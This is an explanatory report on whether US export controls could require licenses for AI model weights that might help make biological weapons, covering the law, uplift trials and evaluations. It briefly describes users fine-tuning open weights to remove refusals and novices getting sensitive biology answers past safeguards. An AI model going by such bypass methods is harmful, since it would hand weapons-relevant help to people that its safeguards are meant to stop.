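# Export Controls on AI Model Weights That Could Help Make Biological Weapons

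## How US export controls work, and what model weights are

Export controls are laws that require a government's permission before certain goods, software or information can leave a country or reach foreign nationals. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy license nuclear equipment and know-how, and the Commerce Department licenses most of what remains. Much of what Commerce licenses is "dual-use", meaning it has both civilian uses and military, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction uses. A fermenter, for example, can grow anthrax as well as vaccine cultures.

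AI models may belong in the same class. A model that helps a laboratory design a therapeutic protein might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, and once the developer posts the model for download, anyone can use it for either purpose. The Commerce Department could notify the developer that sharing the model requires a license, or it could add such models to its list of controlled items. Whether the law permits either step depends on rules developed largely for physical goods and on the technical details of how developers share models.

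### The statute, the agency, the regulations and the list

The power to control exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of that year's defense authorization act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR include the Commerce Control List (CCL), which identifies items that need a license for some or all destinations.

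The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which begins at 50 U.S.C. § 4801, directs the President to control the export of items and, separately, the activities of US persons anywhere in the world that relate to certain weapons, including biological weapons. Under section 4813, the Secretary of Commerce must keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, and create exceptions where warranted.

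Congress attached a statement of policy to these powers. One purpose is to control the release of items for use in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons under the act's definition. But Congress also said that the government should use export controls only after full consideration of the economic impact and only to the extent necessary. It added that controls by one country alone are generally less effective when the same item is widely available from foreign sources.

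The EAR need not use all the power that ECRA grants. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explicitly distinguishes what the regulations cover from the limits of the underlying legal authority. So when the EAR do not cover something, Congress may have withheld the power to control it, or BIS may have that power and have chosen not to use it. In the second case, BIS can extend the controls by amending its own rules, without a new act of Congress.

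### What counts as an export

ECRA's definition of "export" has two branches. The first is shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States in any manner. An "item" is a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use something. Emailing a blueprint abroad is therefore an export. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for the university's researchers, lists video calls, items in a traveler's luggage and downloads from the cloud among the possible methods.

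Under the second branch, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also an export, even if nothing crosses a border. The statute doesn't name this branch, but BIS's *Export*, the section of the EAR that repeats the definition, calls it a "deemed export". That section also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer can run directly. If a professor in Boston explains a controlled production method to a doctoral student on a student visa, the professor has made an export. Boston College notes that the law treats this export as going to the student's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

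A "foreign person" is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (green-card holder) or a member of one of a few protected groups, such as refugees. The professor in the example could therefore speak freely to a student with a green card. The term also covers foreign governments, international organizations, and companies that are not incorporated or organized to do business in the United States.

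US export controls can still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. ECRA defines a "reexport" as sending a controlled item from one foreign country to another, or releasing its technology or source code to a foreign person outside the United States. An "in-country transfer" is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country.

The statute does not define "license". BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines it as the authority BIS grants for an export, a reexport or another regulated activity. A license is specific permission that an exporter must apply for, and BIS can attach conditions to it, suspend it or revoke it. Other agencies take part in the decision, and the applicant pays no fee. Congress has said, in a nonbinding "sense of Congress" statement, that applicants should generally get an answer within 30 days.

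### The questions an exporter asks

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* arranges the regulations into 29 steps. For AI models, these reduce to a few questions.

An exporter first asks whether an item is "subject to the EAR." This wide category covers everything located in the United States, whatever its origin, and everything of US origin, wherever it is. It also covers some foreign-made goods, software and technology that contain more than a set share of controlled US content (usually 25 percent by value, or 10 percent for certain destinations), and some foreign products made directly with particular US technology or software. The most important exclusion for AI is for published information. If an item is outside the EAR, the exporter can usually stop here. BIS warns that an item subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a license, and the exporter uses most of the remaining questions to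 determine whether it does.

The CCL has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, each divided into the same five groups, lettered A to E. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains how to read one. For example, ECCN 1C351 covers certain human and animal pathogens and toxins. The 1 is the category (materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins), and the C is the group (materials). The last three digits show the main reason for control, and numbers from 300 to 399 mean chemical and biological weapons. ECCN 4E091, which BIS wrote for certain AI model weights, is in the computers category (4) and the technology group (E), and its main reason for control is national security (000 to 099).

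| Character in the ECCN | What it shows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | Category | 1 materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins; 3 electronics; 4 computers |
| Letter | Group | A equipment; B test and production equipment; C materials; D software; E technology |
| Last three digits | Main reason for control | 000–099 national security; 100–199 missile technology; 200–299 nuclear nonproliferation; 300–399 chemical and biological |

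Many items subject to the EAR match no entry on the list. They go into a residual class called EAR99, and most ordinary sales of EAR99 items need no license. Exporters classify their own products, although they can ask BIS for a ruling, and a wrong classification does not excuse exporting without a required license.

For a listed item, the exporter next checks the destination. Each ECCN gives one or more reasons for control, and each reason corresponds to a column in the Commerce Country Chart, which has a row for each country. An X where the row and column meet means that the export needs a license. BIS gives a hypothetical example in which an exporter wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad, and the item's ECCN lists national security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad's row has an X in the relevant national security column but not in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a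 license unless an exception applies.

Besides checking the list and the chart, the exporter must consider who will receive the item and what they will do with it. The EAR contain ten "general prohibitions". The first three depend on the list and the chart. The other seven concern conduct, such as dealing with someone whom BIS has barred from exporting, supplying a prohibited user or use, sending goods to an embargoed country, or supporting a weapons program. These seven apply to every item subject to the EAR unless a rule provides otherwise, so even an EAR99 item can need a license, depending on which laboratory receives it. BIS can also impose a license requirement on a particular exporter by notifying it.

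Finally, an exporter who needs a license checks for a license exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. In the Chad case, one exception covers only shipments worth up to $5,000, so it doesn't help. Another might apply, but the exporter has to consult a further part of the rules. License exceptions generally do not override the seven conduct prohibitions. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a license and wait for a decision.

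### Penalties

Willfully violating ECRA, the EAR or a license condition is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The same penalties apply to attempting a violation, conspiring to commit one, or helping someone else commit one.

Civil penalties do not require willfulness, so an exporter can be fined for an honest mistake. The statute sets the maximum at $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments have raised the fixed figure to $374,474, according to BIS's *Penalties*, and eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* shows that the 2025 amounts were still in place in August 2026. Penalties based on transaction value can be much larger. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, settled for $252 million in 2026. A US official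 described that as the statutory maximum, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, which would put the value of the unlawful shipments at about $126 million. A model that someone gives away has no sale price, so the maximum would presumably be the fixed figure for each violation the government could prove.

BIS can deny a violator's export privileges, which may be worse than a fine for a company that depends on exports. The denial bars the violator from every transaction subject to the EAR and makes it illegal for others to take part in an export with them. If BIS believes a violation is imminent or ongoing, it can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days without first hearing from the other side. After certain criminal convictions, the denial can last ten years.

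### Model weights

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its architecture determines which calculations it performs and in what order, and its weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on huge quantities of data, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nearly everything the model has learned is stored in the weights, though a person who opens the file sees only numbers. Someone who has the weights, knows the architecture and owns suitable hardware can run the model.

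Weights are easy to copy and move. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, a model with one billion weights takes up about 2 gigabytes, the size of a digital film, and one with a trillion takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the larger model costs almost nothing, even though training it may be very expensive.

Developers share models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls, and users send questions over the internet and get back answers. The developer can screen both, close the account of someone who asks about culturing a dangerous virus, fix a fault quickly, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download. Open weights are not quite the same as open source, since many developers release the weights but not the training data or training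 code. There are also arrangements in between, such as giving the weights only to approved researchers, but each recipient then holds a complete copy.

An open release is irreversible. Every download is a perfect copy that works without any connection to the developer, who may not know who has one. Taking down the original page stops new downloads from that page, but anyone who already has the file can post it elsewhere. The developer's screening software runs on its own servers, so it does not cover downloaded copies. A user who has the weights can also train them further on a modest set of examples (fine-tuning) until the model no longer refuses harmful requests. A license requirement can keep the file from spreading if it takes effect before release, but after release it can at most govern what people do with existing copies.

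### Four example models

Four invented cases recur in what follows. For each, suppose that officials believe the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Model A is a small biological design tool, meaning a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes or genomes. A laboratory at a US university built it on a modest budget, and its weights fit on a laptop. The laboratory plans to post the weights on a public website alongside a scientific paper, as is common in the field. Several foreign students work on the model and have had access to the files since the project began.

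A US company owns Model B, a general-purpose model that writes text and code and answers questions on almost any subject. The model is closed, meaning that its weights stay on the company's servers. Customers in many countries use it through a website or their own software, but only their questions and the model's answers cross the border. Some engineers who handle the weights are foreign nationals.

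Model C has similar capabilities to Model B, and its developer is also a US company. The difference is that Model C's developer plans to release the weights openly next month. For now, the weights are stored only on the company's own machines.

Model D is a general-purpose model that a Chinese company trained in China and released with open weights last year. People around the world have downloaded it, including in the United States, where some companies run it on their own servers and others have fine-tuned it and posted their versions online. The Chinese company has no US office and could not retrieve the copies.

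## What it means for a model to help make biological weapons

Officials who say that a model could help make a biological weapon might mean that it can correctly answer many questions about virology, that a beginner who uses it is more likely to succeed in a laboratory, or that a world-class team could use it to build a weapon nobody has built before. A case for controlling any of Models A to D would have to rest on one of the last two claims, but most of the available test scores concern the first.

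### Uplift and how to measure it

Researchers call the effect they are looking for "uplift": the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from using a model, compared with the other resources that person has. In the simplest kind of trial, one group gets the internet and another gets the internet plus the model. The researchers then compare how often each group succeeds:

uplift = (success rate with the model) ÷ (success rate without it)

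If 10 percent of people succeed without the model and 15 percent succeed with it, the uplift is 1.5-fold. This ratio does not measure absolute risk: a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 is a larger uplift, 2-fold, but adds only one success for every 10,000 people who try.

The answer also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, according to its April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safeguards) for Claude Mythos Preview. That baseline is sensible for tracking how far AI as a whole has changed the risk. It fits an export control less well, because a license requirement on one model leaves people free to use all the others. The same model might show much less uplift, or none, if the comparison group could also use models that anyone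 can download.

A model that only repeats public facts gives no uplift, since the comparison group can look them up. But finding scattered facts and combining them correctly takes skill, and a model that does this may help a great deal. Anthropic asks outside experts to place its models on a scale that separates the two:

| Score | What the model gave the expert |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search |
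| 1 | A basic summary of published work, like that of a specialist with one or two years' experience |
| 2 | Specific, usable information that saves an expert meaningful time |
| 3 | Guidance comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist |
| 4 | Rare insights that few experts could provide |

Benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions written by experts. The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on it, even in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason for concern. Newer models do better still. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1, against an expert average of 0.221. But the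 test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes it as a measure of knowledge rather than "end-to-end biological misuse capability". A beginner would also have to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and do the laboratory work.

The ratio is not much use for tasks that nobody could do before, because the success rate without the model, which it divides by, is practically zero. Evaluators therefore ask whether people with the model can match the best specialists. Anthropic has a separate threshold for each concern. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can stand in for the rare experts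 whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need for a new type of weapon.

### Language models and biological design tools

A general-purpose language model, such as Model B or Model C, can explain a method, suggest why an experiment failed and help plan a project. It is most useful to people who lack training and have no expert to ask. A biological design tool, such as Model A, mainly helps experts, because its user must know what to ask for, how to judge the proteins or genomes it proposes, and how to make and test them. A trial that gave Model A to undergraduates would probably find no uplift, even if the model were dangerous when used by a specialist.

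There is good evidence that AI design tools can produce a working virus. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University described using the Evo genome models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 yielded viable viruses. The result is some way from a weapon, because these viruses do not infect people, the team started from a small and very well-studied natural virus, and specialists selected and tested the designs. Evo's developers had also excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. It is much less clear how well such tools would do with a human pathogen, and there is less public evidence than for language models.

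The two types of model are also becoming harder to tell apart. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, tested an OpenAI language model that was released to selected organizations in June 2026 (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*). It asked the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. On average, the rebuilt tools achieved 82 percent of the originals' performance. The model also ran protein-design software. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model nearly matched the best performers among 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology, on a task that involves designing RNA sequences.

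A language model may be able to operate a tool like Model A, or build a rough substitute for it. That could increase what experts can do, and might eventually let other people use design tools they could not use alone. Officials therefore could not determine how dangerous Model B or C is by looking only at the information it gives beginners.

### Tests of current models

The newest independent results are for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model with mixed changes from its predecessors and no distinct step change in biology. OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for new threats using a version without safeguards. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that they found the model struggled to combine known ideas into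 creative or novel ones. Another test measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out alone, but OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

Anthropic has the same difficulty. In tests in November 2026, it gave teams 16 hours with Claude Mythos 5.2 to work on scientific scenarios, including one about bacteriophages. Thirteen of the 16 participants in that scenario thought they could not have finished in time without the model, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the conclusion but complains that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have changed it.

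An exercise that Anthropic ran twice illustrates how fragile these results are. Teams of one biologist and one AI expert had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Some of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the others were generalists. In June 2026, with Claude Mythos 5, two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic called its strongest single sign of CB-2 ability. In September, with the slightly more capable Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the specialists came out marginally ahead, though the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Both rounds suggest that the model closes much of the gap between a generalist and a specialist, but five or six teams are too few for the ranking to mean much.

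The notice that BIS sent Anthropic in June 2026 also concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that month that the model did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team working on a novel weapon and materially improve the team's chances, but found it weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious mistakes. When five three-person teams used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan.

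Anthropic had also changed what CB-2 meant. In April the threshold covered significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic conceded then that many models already met this definition, read literally, because they made people more productive, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June the test was whether a model could replace scarce experts. The revision may well be an improvement, but it shows why a government could not simply adopt a company's threshold as a rule.

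The April card also contains a more conventional trial. Biologists with PhDs but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 participants who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 for the ten who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete procedure. Participants who used Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, better than those who used its successor, Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. Differences of this size between small groups are weak evidence about any particular model.

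### Trials with novices

A person with a written plan still has to carry out the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test people in an actual laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

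Only 4 of 77 participants with models (5.2 percent) and 5 of 76 without (6.6 percent) finished the core sequence, a difference well within chance. Participants with models did somewhat better at growing cells, 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, and got further through most of the steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a post hoc statistical analysis and estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might have hindered participants slightly, made no difference or helped quite a lot. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

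This result doesn't prove that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few successes the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The models tested are also more than a year old. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the tasks. Of the 60 people with models who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. Wrong advice from the models was part of the problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Some of the other 31 would presumably have failed at the bench even with better advice, but the result weakens the argument that hands-on skill was the main barrier.

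Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect from models of the same generation when they tested people on computer problems instead of laboratory work. They gave 57 novices biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Almost 90 percent of participants had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. In the laboratory study, by comparison, the gain in success was perhaps 1.4-fold.

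Results from the UK government's AI Security Institute are more worrying. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led testing. After this testing, the institute found in December 2025 that non-experts using models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* adds that the institute tested this in a real laboratory. The result still concerns writing a good procedure, which is easier than producing a virus.

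Earlier studies mostly concerned planning. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that people using Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as an internet-only group at planning how to acquire a biological weapon. This result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. Zhang and colleagues point out, however, that trials like this one had only around 8 to 10 participants. Studies of models from 2023 had found little benefit. In January 2024 the research institute RAND reported no statistically significant difference between teams that planned an attack with a language model and teams that planned without one. The same month, OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students and found small gains from GPT-4 that were also not statistically significant. Those null results were reasonable evidence about the models of the time, but they should carry almost no weight in a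 decision about a model released now.

### Who would decide, and on what evidence

BIS would make the legal decision, but it would need someone to test the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also part of the Commerce Department, could do this, since its work includes assessing the biosecurity risks of AI models. Otherwise, BIS would depend on developers and on outside groups such as SecureBio, which need the developer's cooperation to test a closed model before release.

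Model C's release is a month away, which is too soon for an eight-week laboratory trial, even before counting the months of preparation and analysis. A test like SecureBio's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra is feasible, since SecureBio got access to that model on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13. Officials would have to decide based on benchmarks and the opinions of a few experts, who can disagree widely. Two of the chemists who reviewed Mythos 5.1 compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and Anthropic reports that a third gave it a score of 0.

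The right version to test also depends on how the developer will share the model. Users can remove the safeguards from open weights, so the relevant results for Model C come from a version without them. For Model B, officials could reasonably give some credit to the company's filters, provided nobody steals the weights. Testing Model A would require a panel of specialists, which a university laboratory is unlikely to have assembled. Anyone can test Model D, but researchers running a trial would have to decide whether it belongs among the resources the comparison group already has.

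A developer's own label doesn't prove that a model can help make biological weapons, because a company can adopt the label as a precaution without showing that it is needed. OpenAI is "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High capability in biology and chemistry, and Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, though it says it can't be confident they have. If BIS took these labels as findings, it would also give developers a reason to test less or to describe the results in milder terms.

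Evidence of actual misuse would help but is difficult to interpret. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked several scientists in 2026 whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases, which suggest that trained scientists deserve as much attention as novices. Uplift is a separate question, about how much further the scientists got because of Claude.

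Officials will sometimes be wrong. If they control a harmless Model A, the laboratory can't freely post its work, other scientists can't check or build on it, and the foreign students may lose access to their own project. BIS can lift the requirement later, but it can't undo the delay. If officials clear a dangerous Model C, nobody can recall the weights once they are posted, and in the worst case the result could be a pandemic.

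One way to compare the errors is to treat a control as worth having if p × e × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the model gives serious uplift, L is the expected harm from releasing it if it does, e is the share of that harm the control would prevent, and C is the cost of the control. If, for illustration, L is $100 billion and e is one half, a p of 1 percent would justify a cost of up to $500 million, and a p of 0.01 percent only $5 million. Existing tests can't reliably distinguish those two probabilities. A large enough L would justify controlling almost any capable model on almost no evidence, which is hard to reconcile with Congress's policy of using export controls only to the extent necessary. The result depends just as much on e, which could be close to zero if people can download a comparable model from abroad.

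## Whether model weights are already a controlled item

If the Commerce Control List already covers the weights of a model that can help make biological weapons, BIS needs neither a notice nor a new entry to control them, and some developers may already be breaking the law. None of the list's biological entries mentions AI models, but several cover know-how as well as germs and equipment, and such a model arguably contains know-how.

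### Software, technology or neither

The items ECRA covers are commodities, software and technology. In the EAR, BIS defines a commodity as any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. A drive with a model on it is a commodity, but the weights stored on the drive are an item only if they are software or technology.

Software is a collection of programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process" that a computer can execute, directly or after conversion. Weights don't clearly fit this definition. The instructions for running a model are in the code that implements its architecture, and the weights are the numbers that the code multiplies and adds. A bank's software also reads numbers from a file of account balances, and that file isn't a program. The comparison is imperfect because two models with identical code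 can behave completely differently if their weights differ. Some developers also put code and weights in one file, which contains software on any reading.

Weights fit better under "technology", which the EAR define as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for a few related activities such as repair. A note adds that the information can take any tangible or intangible form, including "models, formulae, tables". BIS probably had engineering models in mind, so the word "models" is weak evidence that weights are covered, but a table of numbers can clearly be technology. Weights are also necessary to operate the model, which is itself an item. BIS put ECCN 4E091, its entry for certain weights, in the technology group, although Cremean (2025) refers to controls on "AI software" in *AI Export Controls*.

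Whether weights count as software or technology matters for foreign staff and students, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, which is software in executable form. A company could give weights to a foreign engineer in California without making an export if they were object code, but not if they are technology.

Weights might conceivably be neither software nor technology under the EAR, but that would not put them beyond BIS's reach for long. ECRA provides that technology "includes" information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, whereas the EAR defines technology to "mean" such information. Because "includes" is broader, the statute can cover things that the present regulations miss, so a developer who won this argument under the EAR might only prompt BIS to amend the regulations.

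### The biological entries

These are the main biological entries on the list:

| ECCN | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1C351 | Named human and animal pathogens and toxins |
| 1C353 | Genetic elements and modified organisms that carry certain genes from listed pathogens, or that code for listed toxins |
| 1C354 | Named plant pathogens |
| 1E001 | Technology for developing or producing many listed materials, including those above |
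| 1E351 | Technology for disposing of listed pathogens and chemicals |
| 2B352 | Equipment for handling biological materials, such as fermenters, centrifugal separators, isolators and DNA synthesizers |
| 2D352 | Software for the DNA synthesizers in 2B352 |
| 2E001, 2E002, 2E301 | Technology for developing, producing and using 2B352 equipment; 2E001 also covers developing 2D352 software |

The control list identifies pathogens by name. In MIT's *Export Control Human and Animal Materials Pathogens Quick Guide*, updated in April 2026, the smallpox virus is 1C351.a.54 and the anthrax bacterium is 1C351.c.1. BIS revises the list from time to time, and a rule in the Federal Register (2024) added the toxin neosaxitoxin. Nearly all these controls on pathogens and their technology come from the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons. The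 group had 43 members, according to BIS in the Federal Register (2023).

The entry for genetic elements, 1C353, depends more on function. UCCS's *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms* summarizes it as covering any gene specific to a listed virus, but a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus only if it is a significant health hazard or could make an organism more able to cause disease. In an advisory opinion on the word "gene", the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) declined to set a minimum length. It presumes that 75 percent of a controlled gene still works unless the exporter has conclusive evidence that it doesn't. If the closest match for a sequence is a protein specific to a listed organism, the entry can apply even at 60 percent similarity. But the entry covers only physical genetic material, so it does not cover a computer file that describes a gene.

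Model A, the university's biological design tool, might seem to belong in 2D352. That entry, which BIS added in 2021, covers only software that is both "designed for" synthesizers that 2B352 covers and "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". A commenter objected that "capable of" would catch software whose makers had no such purpose. BIS replied in the Federal Register (2021) that covering only software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would be far too narrow. Software can therefore meet the "capable of" condition even if its purpose is harmless.

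Model A fails the first condition. It runs on a laptop and proposes a sequence, which someone must then order from a supplier or make on a machine. The laboratory did not design it for a synthesizer, and it does not build anything. If a manufacturer put Model A into a synthesizer's control program, the combined product might meet both conditions. The entry for related technology, 2E001, could then matter too, because Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software* suggests that it could cover proprietary algorithms or design specifications used to develop such software.

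### "Necessary" and "required"

This leaves 1E001 as the most plausible existing control on weights. The entry covers technology "according to the General Technology Note", as CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 774* shows. That note limits the control to technology "required" for a listed item, a narrower test than ECRA's "necessary".

BIS defines "required" as "only that portion" of technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". In its example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A factory using technologies A, B and C can make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz, and it can reach 400 MHz by adding D and E. Only D and E are "required", even though the factory needs all five to make the controlled version.

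A further note covers entries that have no technical threshold, such as viruses. For these entries, the controlled characteristic comes from the item's ordinary dictionary meaning. For a military aircraft, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft for military use counts as required, however minor it is. By the same reasoning, a step peculiar to producing Nipah virus, a deadly virus carried by bats, would be required technology. A general method for keeping cells alive would not be, even though nobody could grow the virus without it. Much of the laboratory troubleshooting that models do well is general in this way.

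### Are the weights themselves the know-how?

The argument that 1E001 already covers some weights needs four premises:

1. Weights are information.
2. That information includes know-how for developing or producing a listed pathogen or toxin.
3. A file that holds such know-how in encoded form is itself the know-how.
4. The know-how is "required" in the EAR's sense.

Nobody is likely to dispute that model weights are information. To be controlled already, they must also be unpublished, since published information is generally outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

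Whether the weights include the know-how depends on the model. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives proprietary methods for producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin as examples of what the EAR cover. Suppose a model without internet access gives an accurate, unpublished method for one of these. The information it used came from its weights, but the method itself may not be stored there. The model may have derived it from general biology, as a good graduate student could, and most tests don't distinguish the two. They also don't show that a model can supply a whole method. In Anthropic's April trial, nobody using Mythos Preview wrote a complete procedure for recovering a virus. An incomplete method might be enough, though, since technology D in BIS's example counts even without E.

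A good argument supports the premise about encoding. An encrypted blueprint is still a blueprint, and the EAR have a separate term, "access information", for the keys and passwords that make encrypted technology readable. On this view, a prompt is a kind of key. If a company trained a small model to recite its confidential manual for producing ricin and then emailed the weights abroad, a court would very likely treat the file as a copy of the manual, because any other result would make the control easy to evade.

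Most models are more like a virologist than an encrypted file. Decrypting a file gives the same document every time, and somebody put that document there. A general-purpose model gives different answers to differently worded questions, some of them wrong, and its developer may never have seen a correct one. A virologist who knows how to grow a listed virus and flies to a conference abroad exports that technology only if she reveals it to someone there. Unlike her knowledge, weights can be copied perfectly by anyone. That is a good reason to consider a new control, but it doesn't show that 1E001 already covers weights.

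The word "required" is the largest obstacle to controlling a model such as Model B. The definition covers "only that portion" of the technology that is peculiarly responsible for the controlled result. In Model B, many of the same weights help produce a sonnet, a tax calculation and a virus protocol, so the government could not easily identify the relevant portion and would have to claim the whole file. The weights' usefulness for harmless work is not a defense by itself, because the definition allows different products to share required technology. But the technology must still be peculiarly responsible for the controlled product.

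BIS gives some idea of what "peculiarly responsible" means in its notes on another defined term, "specially designed". A garage door opener can send a signal to set off an explosive, but its properties are not peculiarly responsible for performing as a controlled detonating device. A device with longer range and signals specific to blasting caps is different because its properties have a "direct and proximate causal relationship" to that function. Model B looks more like the garage door opener, while a model trained solely to make one listed virus grow better looks more like the detonating device. The analogy is only suggestive, since the note concerns a different definition.

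A broad reading would also have the odd result that every developer of a sufficiently capable model had been holding 1E001 technology, and sharing it with foreign staff, without being told. Congress wrote in ECRA that effective controls require a clear understanding, inside and outside the government, of which items they cover. BIS could have settled the point with a public ruling, but in August 2026 the newest opinion on its *Advisory Opinions* page was the one about genes from September 2023. The better view is that 1E001 does not cover the weights of a general-purpose model, though it may cover a model built to store or supply unpublished know-how for a particular listed agent.

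### Answers as exports

A separate theory is that export controls can cover a model's outputs. The EAR define technology by its content, so a detailed, unpublished method for producing ricin is technology whether a chemist or a model wrote it. If a model's answer containing that method goes to a user abroad, or to a foreign person in the United States, someone may have exported it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly leads to this result, and Bloomfield and colleagues apply the same reasoning to biology.

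The theory requires an exporter, which Just Security says is the company that developed and runs the model, at least when one company does both. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" the sending of an item, and the company decides who gets access and which filters apply. The user can't be the exporter because the user receives the information. Civil liability doesn't require intent, so a company might be liable even if a user had tricked the model into answering.

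Some evidence suggests that models can produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit, tested models from four leading US developers on weapons that the State Department controls. Every model answered straightforward questions with information that would likely be controlled in at least one category. The institute did not build anything to check the answers, and it has not disclosed the categories, so the result is weak evidence about pathogens in particular. Khawam and Schnabel both work at the institute, so the two articles are not independent support for the theory.

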